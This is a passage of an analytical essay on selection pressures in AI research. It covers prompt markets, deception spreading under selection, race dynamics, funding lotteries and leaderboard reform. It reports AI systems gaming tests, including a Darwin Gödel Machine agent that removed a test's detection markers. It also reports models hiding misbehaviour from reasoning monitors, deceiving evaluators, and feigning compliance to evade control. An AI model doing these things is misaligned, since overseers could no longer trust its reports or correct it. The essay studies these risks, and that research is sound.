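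Prompts with phrases such as "You are a silent calculator" spread in the token market. They discouraged the model from writing out its working, which it needs to do to get long calculations right. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between tokens used and accuracy was 0.82, and it was almost as strong in the neutral condition. Accuracy was therefore a correlated trait. Nobody rewarded wrong answers, but accuracy collapsed because it depended on tokens, which agents had to pay for.

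The rise in accuracy in the neutral condition was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.117), but ten runs are too few to rule out that rewriting tends to make prompts more careful. If it does, it may account for part of the rise to 94% in the market with fines. Its effect there was probably smaller than in the neutral condition, because on average fewer than one agent went bankrupt each round, so the model rewrote fewer prompts. The fall in accuracy in the token market is stronger evidence of selection than the rise in the market with fines, because rewriting, if anything, pushed accuracy up.

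Pilgrim and colleagues used a single model and one type of task, and chose some settings after a pilot. Their agents never communicated or traded, and neither market priced both accuracy and tokens. Real customers who checked the answers would not keep paying for agents that were right 10% of the time, so the result is most relevant to work that customers cannot or do not check. The pressure is realistic, since most AI systems limit tokens or charge for them.

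In Boudry's terms, these agents were fully domesticated, because people wrote the payment rules and a program they controlled did all the copying. Control over reproduction can keep AI from going feral, but it can't make up for a badly chosen selection rule. Pilgrim and colleagues note that the agents behaved as if selfish, keeping their own costs low and giving useless answers, although no agent was pursuing its own interest. They cite a paper by Ramsey and Tao (2026), *Selfishness is not the reason evolutionary AI is dangerous*, and the experiment fits the position in its title. Selection can make a system harmful simply because a useful trait is expensive.

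Pilgrim and colleagues also review experiments on more serious behaviour than bad arithmetic. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to compete for audiences' approval, and the models' harmful behaviour increased. This change belongs in the Price equation's transmission term because training altered the models themselves. Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had agents play a game of giving over ten generations, with the more successful half surviving each time and advising the newcomers. Under this same selection rule, agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more cooperative, while those based on GPT-4o became less so. Without a neutral condition, it's unclear how much of either change selection caused.

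### When deception brings more copies

Boudry argues that a language model has nothing to gain from deceiving people, because its future copies do not depend on whether the deception works. If anything, he thinks, deception reduces a model's chances of being copied, since laboratories retrain models they catch deceiving. But if testers prefer a model because it hides its mistakes well, and the developer builds the next model from it, then hiding mistakes leads to more copies, even if the model has no goals.

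Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, works out what follows if deception has this effect. Mutations in DNA are mostly small, random and reversible, but an AI that designs its own successor could produce something completely different. Harris also assumes that its descendants never return to an earlier design. He therefore represents evolution as a tree of possible programs, with branches from each program to the successors it might design, each with its own probability. People cannot choose the branches, but they control each program's fitness, defined as how much computing power they give its descendants.

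Immediate fitness doesn't decide which lineage wins. Harris uses the lineage exponent, the factor by which a program's descendants multiply per generation in the long run:

g = lim Z(s)^(1/s) as s → ∞

Keeping only the programs with the highest current fitness can discard those that would have more descendants in the long run. Suppose a program's fitness is the average number of direct descendants it leaves. Program A has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have 1.5, while program B has a fitness of 1 and all its descendants have 2. In the first generation, A has three times as many descendants as B. By the fifth, B has slightly more (16 to 15.2), and its lead keeps growing because its lineage doubles each generation while A's grows by a factor of 1.5.

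Average fitness can fall forever in this model, for example if every program designs a worse successor. Harris proves that average fitness rises to the highest reachable level if fitness has an upper limit and every program has some minimum chance of producing a "locked" copy. A locked copy only copies itself, so the population cannot lose a good design.

He then supposes that fitness is the sum of a contribution from real capability and one from deceiving human evaluators, and that the two traits vary independently. Under the same conditions, both contributions rise to their maximum, so selection spreads deception along with the capability people wanted. Suppose, for example, that capability contributes 1 or 2 to fitness, successful deception adds 0.5, and all four combinations start out equally common. If programs simply copy themselves, after ten generations 90% of them are both capable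 and deceptive, and almost all the rest are capable and honest.

If people caught deceptive systems often enough that deception reduced fitness on average, then by the same mathematics selection would favour honesty. The disagreement with Boudry is therefore partly about how well evaluators detect deception. Retraining penalises only the deception that laboratories detect, so a system that deceived people only where they couldn't check would keep its advantage.

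Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, varied the quality of the evaluation. Each simulated model held a set of beliefs, each with a score on an alignment test and a true value to the world. Models with higher test scores left more copies. Eicher called a belief deceptive if it scored well but was harmful. When scores were unrelated to true value, the share of deceptive beliefs rose from an expected 25% at the start to an average of 35% at the end. When the two matched perfectly, there were no deceptive beliefs. Stronger selection had little effect on the final share and mainly affected how quickly the population reached it.

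Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective tests, such as performance on a well-defined computing task, so that systems gain nothing by deceiving people. He accepts that they might still exploit flaws in the tests. His model leaves out communication between AI systems and the merging of their code. It also assumes that capability and deception vary independently, which may be unrealistic because a more capable system is probably better at deceiving people.

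### Helping people as insurance

In Harris's model, people allocate computing power in every generation. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) considers AI systems that can pay for copies of themselves, for example with revenue they earn. In each generation, a system either uses part of its resources to help people or uses all of them to copy itself.

Selection could favour AI systems that help humanity, even though any general benefit to humanity also reaches the systems that did nothing. All the systems in a lineage may share the same software and data centres, so a single failure can stop them all at once. If people mainly restore the systems that helped them, helping makes a lineage more likely to survive such a failure. A lineage that never helped would grow faster in normal times but might disappear at the first failure.

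Let p be the chance of such a failure in each generation, and c the share of a system's resources that helping costs. People restore a helpful system with probability s and an unhelpful one with probability 1 − s. The lineage's own capacity for restoring itself is h times the human capacity. If people offer no other rewards, the lineage that grows fastest in the long run spends this share of its activity on helping:

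f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s + h)/(2s − 1)

If the result is negative, the share is zero, and if it is above 1, the share is 1. With p = 2% and c = 10%, the formula gives:

| Probability that people restore a helpful system (s) | Self-restoration relative to human capacity (h) | Share of activity that helps people |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 20% |
| 95% | 0 | 15% |
| 90% | 0 | 8% |
| 85% | 0 | 0% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% |
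| 100% | 25% | 0% |

In this example, even perfect judgement by people sustains only a modest amount of help, and a few mistakes or a little self-reliance eliminate it. Regular rewards can sustain much more. If a helpful system receives enough extra resources in normal times to make up for what it loses by helping, selection favours helping all the time. But people have to work to tell helpful systems from unhelpful ones, and those who leave this work to others get most of the same benefits, so the rewards may not last.

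Lo and Zhao find that penalties must be strong enough to discourage unhelpful behaviour, but if they are too strong and evaluation is imperfect, systems do better by evading control or only appearing to comply. They cite an experiment in which developers penalised models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning, and the models learned to conceal it. In both Lo and Zhao's model and Harris's, the quality of human judgement can determine whether selection produces helpful systems or ones that merely seem helpful.

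### When AI does more of the research

As AI takes over more research, new versions of AI systems can appear faster, and people may judge fewer of them. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares three ways for a population to adapt after its environment changes. At first, only one individual in 10,000 has the best behaviour for the new environment, and the rest lose some growth.

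With natural selection alone, the population took about 145 generations to eliminate 99% of this loss, because the descendants of a tiny minority had to take over. When individuals could also learn and pass on what they had learned, it took 22 generations. Learning closed a tenth of the gap to the best behaviour in each generation, so about a tenth of the gap was left after 22. Because the loss is roughly proportional to the square of the gap, only about 1% of the loss remained. In the third version, individuals also made altered copies of themselves and kept the best. Adaptation then took 6.2 generations with one copy per generation and 3.9 with ten.

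These are generations in a model, and they don't translate directly into months of AI research. A company can rewrite an agent's prompt in seconds, but training a new frontier model takes far longer. Automation may therefore speed up selection among prompts and small programs much more than among the largest models.

Faster search also doesn't protect against a bad target. Suppose the best value for some behaviour is 0.60, but the evaluator rewards values close to 0.55. In Lo and Zhao's model, self-improving individuals get most of the way from 0.40 to 0.55 in about six generations, and more search gets them there sooner. Individuals at 0.60 eventually take over because they do better in the real environment, but their advantage is only about 0.5% per generation. Starting from one in 10,000, they would need around 1,800 generations to make up half the population.

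Something similar happened in the Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental system that repeatedly alters coding agents, tests them and keeps the successful versions. Lo and Zhao recount that one agent got a perfect score on a test for false claims about using software tools. It had removed the markers that the test used to detect such claims, so the test no longer measured what the researchers cared about. Müller and colleagues think the system is moving closer to an ecosystem. Boudry disagrees, because people chose the benchmarks and none of the agents reproduced on its own, which makes it still a breeder setting.

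The danger is smaller where a computer can check the result completely, because no matter how many ideas are tried, none can pass just by looking convincing. In September, about 10,000 OpenAI agents worked for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, sharing intermediate findings and building on the promising ones. They then spent 17 hours putting their proof into a form that a computer could verify.

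Much research has no such check, and developers may ask another AI system to judge which new design is better. Harris's result on deception would still apply, because the mathematics is the same whether the evaluator is a person or a machine. Any designs that gain computing power by exploiting an AI judge's mistakes will spread. If the judge descends from the same models as the designs it compares, it may also share their faults and fail to notice them.

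## Whether the process depends on what its participants want

If AI research has a drive, its direction should stay the same when its participants and their aims change. Andrew Critch gives the most general version of this idea in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). A robust agent-agnostic process tends towards the same result whichever agents (people, companies or AI systems) carry out its steps.

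Critch gives the example of a group walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one walker, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, so the process is robust. The people at the front choose the route and those at the back follow, but they can swap places without changing where the group ends up, so the process is also agent-agnostic. Persuading the whole group to go elsewhere may be easier than persuading one member to leave it. Critch suspects the same is true of some dangerous paths in AI development. Fixing or shutting down one company's systems might not be enough, and might be harder than changing the conditions under which all the companies compete.

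The example also shows a limit of the idea, because everyone in the group wants dinner. If other hungry people replaced every member, the group would still arrive, but people who had already eaten would have no reason to go. A process can therefore continue when its people are replaced but stop when their aims are replaced too. The strong claim about drives requires it to continue in both cases.

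Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the concept, explains that "agent-agnostic" refers to cases where roles, such as producer and consumer, explain more than the particular firms that fill them. Some roles come with aims, as when anyone who runs a company has to pay bills and satisfy investors, whatever else they care about. The claim is therefore most plausible for jobs that leave little room for personal aims.

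### The production web

Critch's main example is a story about a "production web". Companies adopt software that can do a manager's job, and those that don't adopt it fall behind. Highly automated companies in construction, materials and utilities begin to trade mostly with one another, until they no longer need people. Their goods are so cheap that regulators find it hard to show any harm. Eventually the companies use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and humanity dies out.

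In another version, the software replaces engineers before managers. In a third, banks automate themselves to keep up with the companies, and countries with strict rules either loosen them or lose importance. Every version ends the same way, which Critch attributes to competitive pressure. He describes this pressure as a control loop in which faster producers grow and slower ones shrink, whoever they are. But he also wrote the endings, so their agreement illustrates the idea without testing it.

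In the comments on the post, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano asked where the harm would come from if each company's AI systems did what its owners wanted. Such a company would automate, trade and produce as efficiently as any other, but it would use the proceeds to benefit its shareholders, who also need oxygen. If oxygen ran short, its systems would work as hard to secure it as they had to build factories. If they saw the disaster coming and didn't tell the board, they would not be serving their owners. Christiano concluded that the scenario was dangerous to the extent that its AI systems were faulty.

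Critch replied by describing how owners might loosen their control step by step. At first, an automated chief executive meets the board regularly to check that it is doing what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the chief executive to hold fewer of them. It warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, and the board tells it to go ahead anyway. All the boards wish the others would stop doing this, but they fail to reach an agreement, which Critch calls a bargaining failure.

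Christiano answered that a system which keeps its owners happy from day to day while drifting away from what they really want is a standard example of misaligned AI. He also thought that companies would gain very little by neglecting people. Suppose wealth grows in proportion to the share of income that its owners reinvest. Most of the economy reinvests 99%, while one group spends more on people and reinvests 95%. By the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, the group's wealth has grown about 6,900-fold, so it still has 69% of its original share. (Christiano's own rough estimate was about half.)

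The result depends on how much it costs to look after people. A group that reinvested only 25%, which Christiano says is roughly the world's present savings rate, would grow about tenfold in the same time, and its share would fall to a thousandth of what it was.

Economic theory gives Christiano some support. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) reviews models of which investors keep their wealth in the long run. If investors can trade claims on every possible event, whether they keep their wealth depends on their patience and the accuracy of their beliefs. In that case, investors who eventually want to spend their money on human welfare are at no disadvantage, as long as they are willing to wait. When some of these claims can't be traded, however, investors with correct beliefs can lose out. If overoptimistic buyers push up asset prices, those investors may reasonably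 decide to spend more and save less, and their share of wealth then shrinks.

Critch thought that neglecting people could bring a larger advantage early on. He imagined two cultures that both want to preserve human values. A subculture that cares only about growth forms inside one of them and makes it more productive. The other culture copies this to keep up, and by then neither can easily rein in its subculture. Christiano asked why people who care only about growth should outcompete people who invest just as hard for the sake of human welfare. Critch answered that groups with one simple aim may find it easier to cooperate than groups with many. Christiano doubted that this applied to competing firms. He argued that an American manufacturer that gave its techniques to Chinese rivals would do worse than one that sold them, so selection would not favour giving them away.

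By the end of their exchange, Critch and Christiano agreed that it would help if AI served its owners better and if companies bargained better. They still disagreed about whether companies with well-behaved AI would fail to make a bargain that all of them wanted. Carl Shulman, who sided with Christiano, argued that honest AI advisers would warn governments of an approaching disaster, and that the few governments with the power to prevent it could reach an agreement. Critch estimated at least a 10% chance that, this century, competing cultures would gradually give up control of their technology until humanity died out.

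Another of Critch's stories answers Christiano's question more directly. Two countries monitor each other's weapons, and each promises to annihilate the other if it detects an attack. A detection system malfunctions, and the resulting war kills everyone. The outcome is the same whether people or machines give the order to retaliate. Both governments wanted a credible threat and got one, and the danger came from combining the two threats. The war also required the malfunction, and Critch accepts that it could be called an accident. But better engineering would only make such a war less likely, while an agreement to withdraw the threats would remove the danger.

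### Traps with and without selection

The popular version of Critch's argument is *Meditations on Moloch*, a 2014 essay by the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander. Language Log's *"Moloch's bargain"?* (2025) traces the title to Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*, which uses the name of an ancient god associated with child sacrifice. Alexander answers the question "if everyone hates the current system, who perpetuates it?" with "Moloch". He talks about the system as if it were an agent to draw attention to the fact that it isn't one.

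Alexander describes a pattern in which competitors can get ahead by sacrificing something they value. Those who make the sacrifice prosper, and the others have to follow or drop out. In the end nobody is ahead, and they have all lost what they sacrificed.

Two of his examples work differently. In an imaginary country, every citizen must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and help kill anyone who breaks the rules or fails to enforce them. All the citizens hate this, but each obeys because they expect the others to enforce it. In the other example, rats live on a crowded island. Some give up art to spend more time looking for food, and fewer of these rats die, so after enough generations no rat makes art.

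In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick distinguished two kinds of pattern that need no designer. Some exist because a filter removes whatever doesn't fit them, and others exist because people keep adjusting to one another. The rats lose their art through filtering, while the citizens continue their shocks through mutual adjustment.

The two kinds of process respond differently to new participants. If other people who hated electric shocks took the citizens' places, the shocks would continue as long as the newcomers expected one another to enforce the rules. If they all learned that nobody would enforce the rules any more, the shocks could stop the same day. Changing the rats' expectations would not save their art, because the artists would still get less food. To save it, someone would have to limit the population or share out the food.

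Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* objects that Alexander seems to assume people are 100% selfish, and argues that even lowering this to 95% gives kindness a chance. Whether such a small change is enough depends on the kind of trap. When people are adjusting to one another, a little goodwill can make them more willing to trust each other. When the trap works by filtering participants, goodwill lasts only if something outside the competition keeps renewing it.

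In the 1970s and 1980s, the political theorist Jon Elster criticized functional explanations, which account for a practice by its benefits. An example would be that AI companies make bold predictions because these attract investment. Elster insisted that such an explanation needs a mechanism through which the benefit keeps the practice going. The mechanism could be selection, if companies that made bold predictions raised more money and grew faster than the others. It could also be ordinary planning, if managers noticed that the predictions worked. Or the managers might simply believe what they say, in which case the investment is a side effect and doesn't explain the predictions. Critch's control loop outlines such a mechanism, but anyone who applies it to a particular channel has to show that its parts are there.

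### Economists on the survival of firms

Economists have discussed a similar question about firms since 1950. Textbooks assumed that firms maximise profit, although real managers rarely have enough information to do so. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that an economist could predict much of what happens without assuming anything about motives, because firms that make a profit survive, whether through skill or luck, and firms that make losses disappear.

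Armen Alchian asks readers to imagine thousands of travellers leaving Chicago by roads chosen at random, only one of which has petrol stations. An economist who knows this can predict which road will still have traffic later, though no traveller planned anything. If the petrol moves to another road, the traffic will move too, even if no traveller changes course.

Alchian noted that survivors need only do better than their actual competitors. "Even in a world of stupid men there would still be profits," he wrote. Milton Friedman went further in 1953, arguing that selection justifies treating firms as if they maximised profit. But Blume and Easley stress that selection can act only on behaviour that somebody tries. If no AI laboratory tries a way of working that is both safer and more profitable, competition between them can't reveal it.

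Winter (1964), in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm*, asked what conditions selection would need to have the effect Friedman expected. Profitable firms must grow at the expense of others. They must also keep doing what made them profitable, because if they changed their behaviour at random, their growth would not make the profitable behaviour more common. In later work with Richard Nelson, Winter treated a firm's routines as the counterpart of genes. Hodgson and Knudsen (2004) credit the two with bringing variation, replication and selection together in a theory of firms. Nelson and Winter found that profit maximisers came to dominate one of their models, but prices in that model were fixed and every firm had access to the same technology.

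The result can fail when prices are not fixed. Growing firms change the prices everyone faces, which may make a different way of doing business the most profitable. Blume and Easley showed in 2002 that the process may then never settle, and that inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones.

Selection may also be too slow or too noisy. *Special Issue Introduction* (2017), a review of evolutionary theories of organisations, points out that founding and closing companies takes time, so today's companies may not be the ones that selection would eventually favour. It also describes a model in which luck persists from year to year and is occasionally extreme. Over time, very good results in this model owe more to luck than to skill, so selection can work against the most skilful firms.

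In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), the political scientist Allan Dafoe used similar reasoning to explain why societies sometimes seem unable to choose their technology. Military and economic competition can keep development on a narrow path, because societies that refuse a useful technology become poorer or lose wars. Dafoe argued that inventors and users make real choices at a small scale, but that over long periods and across many societies, the choices that competition punishes become rare. By that standard, a decade of work at a few laboratories is a short time for competition to eliminate choice.

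### Five tests for a drive

Replacing the people is the most direct test, but its result depends on who counts as a participant. If new researchers take over every laboratory while hiring committees still count papers, the field may well keep its direction, but it may not if the committee members are replaced too. So someone who claims that a field has a direction of its own should say which rule stays in place when the people change.

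Experiments on language models show how much the rule matters. In El and Zou's study of models trained to win over audiences, a 6.3% increase in simulated sales came with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, according to the abstract reprinted on Language Log. The models became more deceptive even when told to remain truthful. In Pham and colleagues' race, by contrast, instructions about an executive's attitude to risk greatly changed the models' behaviour. One likely reason for the difference is that El and Zou trained their models by rewarding success with the audience, whereas Pham and colleagues did not retrain the models that lost.

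The number of competitors and generations determines how much selection can do. In a standard model from population genetics, one laboratory at a time closes at random and a copy of another takes its place. Suppose a single laboratory has a practice that makes it 10% more likely than the others to be copied. Among 100 laboratories, this advantage raises the practice's chance of eventually taking over about ninefold, from 1% to 9.1%. Among five laboratories, it raises the chance by only a fifth, from 20% to 24%.

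The speed of selection also depends on the length of a generation. A practice that spreads 10% faster than its rival in each generation needs about 23 generations to grow from half the population to 90%. That takes more than two centuries if research groups need ten years to produce a new generation of groups, but about three weeks if a company rewrites its agents' prompts every day.

The process leaves more room for participants' aims when losers imitate the winners than when they exit, because a company that copies a rival's policy can still drop it later. Alchian regarded imitation as the economic counterpart of heredity, so selection can still work through imitation when people copy success without understanding it.

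Comparing the field with a world without selection guards against mistaking luck for a trend. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians form pairs and toss coins. Each pair plays until the winner of the first toss loses the lead. With one toss a second for eight hours a day, most pairs finish almost at once, but roughly a hundred of the million pairs are still playing after ten years. Someone who studied only those pairs might look for a method behind the leaders' success. Similarly, a laboratory's long lead is weak evidence of a better method unless one knows how many laboratories started and how much luck was involved.

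A final question is whether participants who understood the process could stop it. If one of them could stop it alone, there is little reason to say the process has a drive. If they could stop it only by acting together, the obstacle is the kind of bargaining failure that Critch describes. If even an agreement would not help, because those who kept it would lose ground to newcomers, the process most closely resembles natural selection.

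The table applies the tests to the five channels.

| Channel | Would the direction survive new people? | Competitors and generations | What losers do | Comparison without selection | Could foresight stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | Probably, if committees still count papers and few newcomers choose slower work | Thousands of groups, about ten years each | Leave research or copy successful groups | None for real groups | Yes, if institutions change what they reward |
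| Benchmarks | Yes for rising scores, uncertain for any particular method | Thousands of methods, a few months each | Their developers switch to the winning method | Partial: identical models can get different ranks | Yes, as when OpenAI rejected two coding tests |
| Money and computing power | Perhaps for concentration, uncertain for the choice of technology | A few large funders, several years per investment | Projects close and staff move to popular approaches | Only in theory, as in the urn example | Partly, but contracts bind successors |
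| Races between laboratories | Only if the newcomers also want to win | A handful of laboratories, almost no generations | Mostly stay in the race and imitate | None | Often, if they can trust or verify one another |
| Copying of AI systems | Yes in a simulated market with fixed payment rules | Many copies, from minutes to months each | Developers stop copying them | Yes, in Pilgrim and colleagues' experiment | Yes, while people control the copying |

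The last row has the clearest evidence of selection because it includes a comparison without selection. But in that channel, as Boudry objects, people still do the breeding. Publication has enough groups for selection to work, but nobody can compare real science with a version in which careers don't depend on papers.

### A handful of laboratories

Frontier laboratories are the hardest case. They have the most influence on what AI can do, and they are the competitors most people mean when they say that nobody can stop. Yet by the tests above, selection among so few laboratories should be weak, especially since most are new.

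Some also have protection that small firms lack. A laboratory inside a large, profitable company can survive a bad model because the parent company pays the bills. Friedman made an exception for such cases, since outside resources can keep an unprofitable business alive. *Special Issue Introduction* describes William Barnett's finding that large organisations are less likely to fail even when they are weak competitors. When Meta's models disappointed, the company reorganised its AI division and carried on.

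Even if laboratories did fail often, the survivors might not be the ones that had pursued profit best. Schaffer showed in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* that a firm with market power can improve its relative chances by giving up some profit if its rivals lose more. Suppose two laboratories would each earn $10 billion, but one gives away a good model, which reduces its own profit to $8 billion and its rival's to $5 billion. If investors abandon whichever laboratory earns less, the one that gave away its model survives. If 100 rivals shared the same $5 billion loss, each would lose only $50 million, and the laboratory that gave away its model would come last. It is therefore harder to predict what competition will favour when there are few competitors.

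The pressure on the laboratories can still be strong. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams take risks only because of rivalry, which is mutual adjustment in Nozick's sense. But a leader who cared less about winning would choose differently, and the training delays of 2026 suggest that leaders have at least some freedom to do so.

Selection might still act on the leaders. There may be only five or ten leading laboratories, but hundreds of people could run them, and boards can replace a chief executive far more quickly than a market can eliminate a company. If boards and investors regularly prefer people who want to go faster, the leaders' aims are partly a product of competition. Testing this would require comparing the people who got these jobs with those who were passed over or left, to see whether caution made the difference. A few famous departures would not settle the question, since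 people leave for many reasons.

Filtering and strategic pressure also lead to different predictions about an agreement to slow down. If laboratories race mainly because each expects the others to, a verifiable agreement should slow all of them within months, with the same people in charge. If competition instead removes cautious leaders and companies, signatories who keep to it should gradually lose posts, staff and investors to people who never signed.

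## Ways to change what the field selects for

An agreement to slow down would weaken the competition between laboratories. Reformers can also change the selection rule, protect the variety of work available for selection, or restrict copying. In Gardner's version of the Price equation, the selection term depends on the slope of fitness on a trait and the trait's variance. Weaker competition only flattens the slope, whereas a new rule can reverse it, so that careful groups leave more successors than fast ones. Protecting unpopular work maintains the variance, so that a later rule can still select for different work. Limits on copying reduce the number of successors a winner can have.

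### Funding lotteries

In Smaldino and McElreath's simulation, laboratories became less rigorous because the ones with the most publications founded the next generation. Universities are slow to change how they hire, so Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens tested whether funders and journals could halt the decline while hiring stayed the same (*Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science*, 2019).

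Their model again has 100 laboratories. Each starts with a false-positive rate of 5%, and successors inherit their parent's rate with small random changes. Laboratories now also need money, because every study costs one unit and a laboratory with none left has to stop. In each round, ten randomly chosen laboratories apply for a single grant, worth between 10 and 85 units depending on the experiment.

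When the grant went to the applicant with the most papers, false findings took over the literature. A pure lottery slowed this down but ended with a result no better, because it removed the funder's preference for long publication lists but not the hiring committees'. If one hypothesis in ten is true and statistical power is 0.8, a laboratory with a 5% false-positive rate gets about 13 positive results from 100 studies, while one with a 50% rate gets 53, so the same grant produces about four times as many papers at the careless laboratory.

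Giving every grant to the applicant with the lowest false-positive rate kept research reliable as long as grants were small. With large grants, a laboratory that won one early could work for a long time without applying again, and which methods spread again depended on the number of papers. Real funders also don't know any laboratory's false-positive rate.

Two compromises require less knowledge. A funder can give some grants to the most rigorous applicants and distribute the rest by lottery. Smaldino and colleagues found that this benefited research even if only about 20% of the grants went to the rigorous applicants. A funder can also exclude applicants below a minimum standard and hold a lottery among the others. Excluding only laboratories with a false-positive rate of 30% or more would, in many cases, cut the share of false findings in the literature by 60% compared with a pure lottery.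 In practice, funders would have to judge rigour by signs such as open data and preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan before collecting results.

If AI makes proposals easy to write, groups could gain an advantage by submitting more of them. The simulation leaves this problem out, because no laboratory in it can apply more often than another. Suppose one in four qualifying proposals wins. A group that submits two would win half a grant on average, and a group that submits eight would win two. A limit on proposals per researcher would remove this advantage.

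### Negative results and better review

The same simulation tested two journal reforms: publishing more negative results and catching more errors in review. The model's rules are simple enough that we can calculate how each reform affects a careful laboratory (5% false positives) and a careless one (50%).

| Negative results that journals publish | Errors that reviewers catch | Careful laboratory's papers per 100 studies | Careless laboratory's papers per 100 studies | False share of the careless laboratory's papers |
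|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 12.5 | 53.0 | 85% |
| 90% | None | 91.3 | 95.3 | 49% |
| None | 90% | 8.5 | 12.5 | 36% |
| 50% | 50% | 53.5 | 53.5 | 43% |
| 80% | 80% | 77.6 | 53.3 | 17% |

The careless laboratory loses its advantage only when the first two percentages add up to 100. This agrees with the simulations, in which either reform alone had to be almost perfect to work, while the two together worked at lower, though still high, levels.

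Reviewers who catch 90% of errors greatly improve the literature, but the careless laboratory still publishes almost 50% more papers than the careful one, so its methods continue to spread. Smaldino and colleagues saw this in most of their experiments, where published findings improved much more than the laboratories did. They warn that such a field is fragile, because poor research would fill the journals again if something disrupted peer review.

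These results are optimistic in one respect, because careful work takes no longer than careless work in this model. The researchers expect that the reforms would be less effective if careful work took longer. They also point out that the most rigorous research can be trivial, and that nobody knows how rewards for rigour would interact with rewards for novelty.

### Rules for leaderboards

A leaderboard is easier to reform than a profession because one organiser sets its rules. Singh and colleagues recommend five changes to Chatbot Arena. The most important is to permanently publish every score, including those of private variants. A company could still test 27 versions of a model, but readers would see all 27 results and could discount the best one.

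They also want a public limit on private testing, and suggest three variants per company at a time. With three equally good variants and independent noise, the highest score is on average about 0.85 standard deviations too high, compared with 2.0 for 27 variants. But a company could still test 27 variants in nine batches, so a limit on simultaneous tests also needs full publication.

The remaining changes concern which models get votes and which stay on the site. On some days, OpenAI's or Google's models received up to 34% of the traffic, ten times the maximum for the research institute Allen AI. Singh and colleagues want the site to favour pairs of models whose ranking is most uncertain, retire weak models at the same rate whether they are closed or open, and list every removal. The site had silently dropped 205 of 243 public models and officially listed only 47 as retired. Removals can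 distort the ranking because the Bradley–Terry method compares models partly through the opponents they share.

A promise alone did not solve the problem. After the company Cohere asked about unequal treatment in November 2024, the organisers published a policy committing them to consistent sampling, but Cohere's researchers continued to see differences, which prompted their full study.

Companies could respond by testing variants on their own panels of users and entering only the best. That would be much less harmful, because a variant's luck in the private test wouldn't carry over to new votes from other people, so its public score would be unbiased.

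### Safety scores that measure capability

Safety benchmarks could be used to reward caution, but they can fail even if nobody manipulates them. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues found that language models with greater general capability also tended to score higher on many safety benchmarks. The title refers to presenting ordinary capability gains as progress in safety. They proposed that safety research should pursue goals that are empirically separable from general capability.

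If a safety score has a correlation of 0.9 with capability, capability accounts for 81% of the variation in the score. A laboratory selecting models by that score would mostly be selecting the most capable ones. An evaluator could subtract the part that capability predicts, but the remaining 19% would contain all the noise as well as any safety unrelated to capability. If noise made up 10 of those 19 points, a ranking based on the remainder would depend more on luck than on safety. It would also ignore the ways capability improves safety, since a model that makes fewer mistakes about drug doses is safer to consult.

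European Commission researchers repeated the warning in their 2025 review of benchmark criticism. Lotfi and colleagues wrote in 2026 that refusal rates, bias metrics and similar scores represent real progress, but that researchers still optimise them before checking whether they track the intended goals. They want researchers to keep measuring safety, but to validate each measure before it is used to decide what gets published or funded.

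### Keeping more kinds of research alive

Even with a better rule, the field can choose only among ideas that people are still working on. To keep more ideas going, Lotfi and colleagues propose that conferences rank submissions separately by several criteria and accept the best from each list. Suppose paper A scores 9 for novelty and 2 for benchmark performance, B scores 6 and 7, and C scores 4 and 9. If a conference has two places, averaging the scores will select B and C, while taking the top paper from each list will select A and C.

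The 2014 paper that introduced generative adversarial networks is an example of what such a rule should protect. It did not claim to produce better images than existing methods, and one reviewer wrote that it might not be strong enough for the conference. It became one of the most cited papers in machine learning. But the conference accepted it under ordinary rules, so the case is weak evidence that reviewers need new ones.

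Lotfi and colleagues would also choose at random between papers of nearly equal quality. Hurried reviewers tend to rely on whatever is easy to check, such as a benchmark score. When many of them take the same shortcut, they err in favor of the same papers, and adding reviewers doesn't correct the bias. Suppose 100 equally good papers compete for 50 places, and half of them report a record score. If reviewers using the shortcut would give 40 places to the papers with record scores, a random draw would reduce that to about 25. But the draw would come too late if reviewers had already used the same shortcut to decide which papers were good enough to enter it.

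The third proposal from Lotfi and colleagues is to protect venues and funding for work that cannot yet compete on the usual tests. The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* already judges papers without requiring novelty or a better score. They suggest supporting exploratory work for a limited time and then tracking what became of it. They concede that nobody can reliably tell a neglected breakthrough from work that deserves neglect. They would still require protected research to be excellent by some standard, such as rigour or clarity.

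Nobody has tested these proposals together in AI research. The best support comes from models like the one by Fazelpour and colleagues, in which researchers who all followed the same advice often settled too early on a fairly good method. Protected venues could also fail for the same reason as pure lotteries. If hiring committees ignore papers in these venues, the people who publish there will leave few successors.

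Lotfi and colleagues argue that the proposals are needed even though rich companies can already afford long exploratory projects. If the field relied on those companies, they say, a few companies would choose the questions and would have little commercial reason to work on problems whose solutions benefit everyone.

### Sanctions and rewards in race models

Interventions aimed at laboratories mostly try to change what a company gains by cutting corners. In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (2020), Han, Pereira and colleagues extended their model of a short race in which unsafe developers are faster but may lose everything in a setback. They added safe developers who punish an unsafe rival by slowing it down, which also slows them down somewhat. Real developers might do this by reporting misconduct to the authorities or refusing to share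 knowledge.

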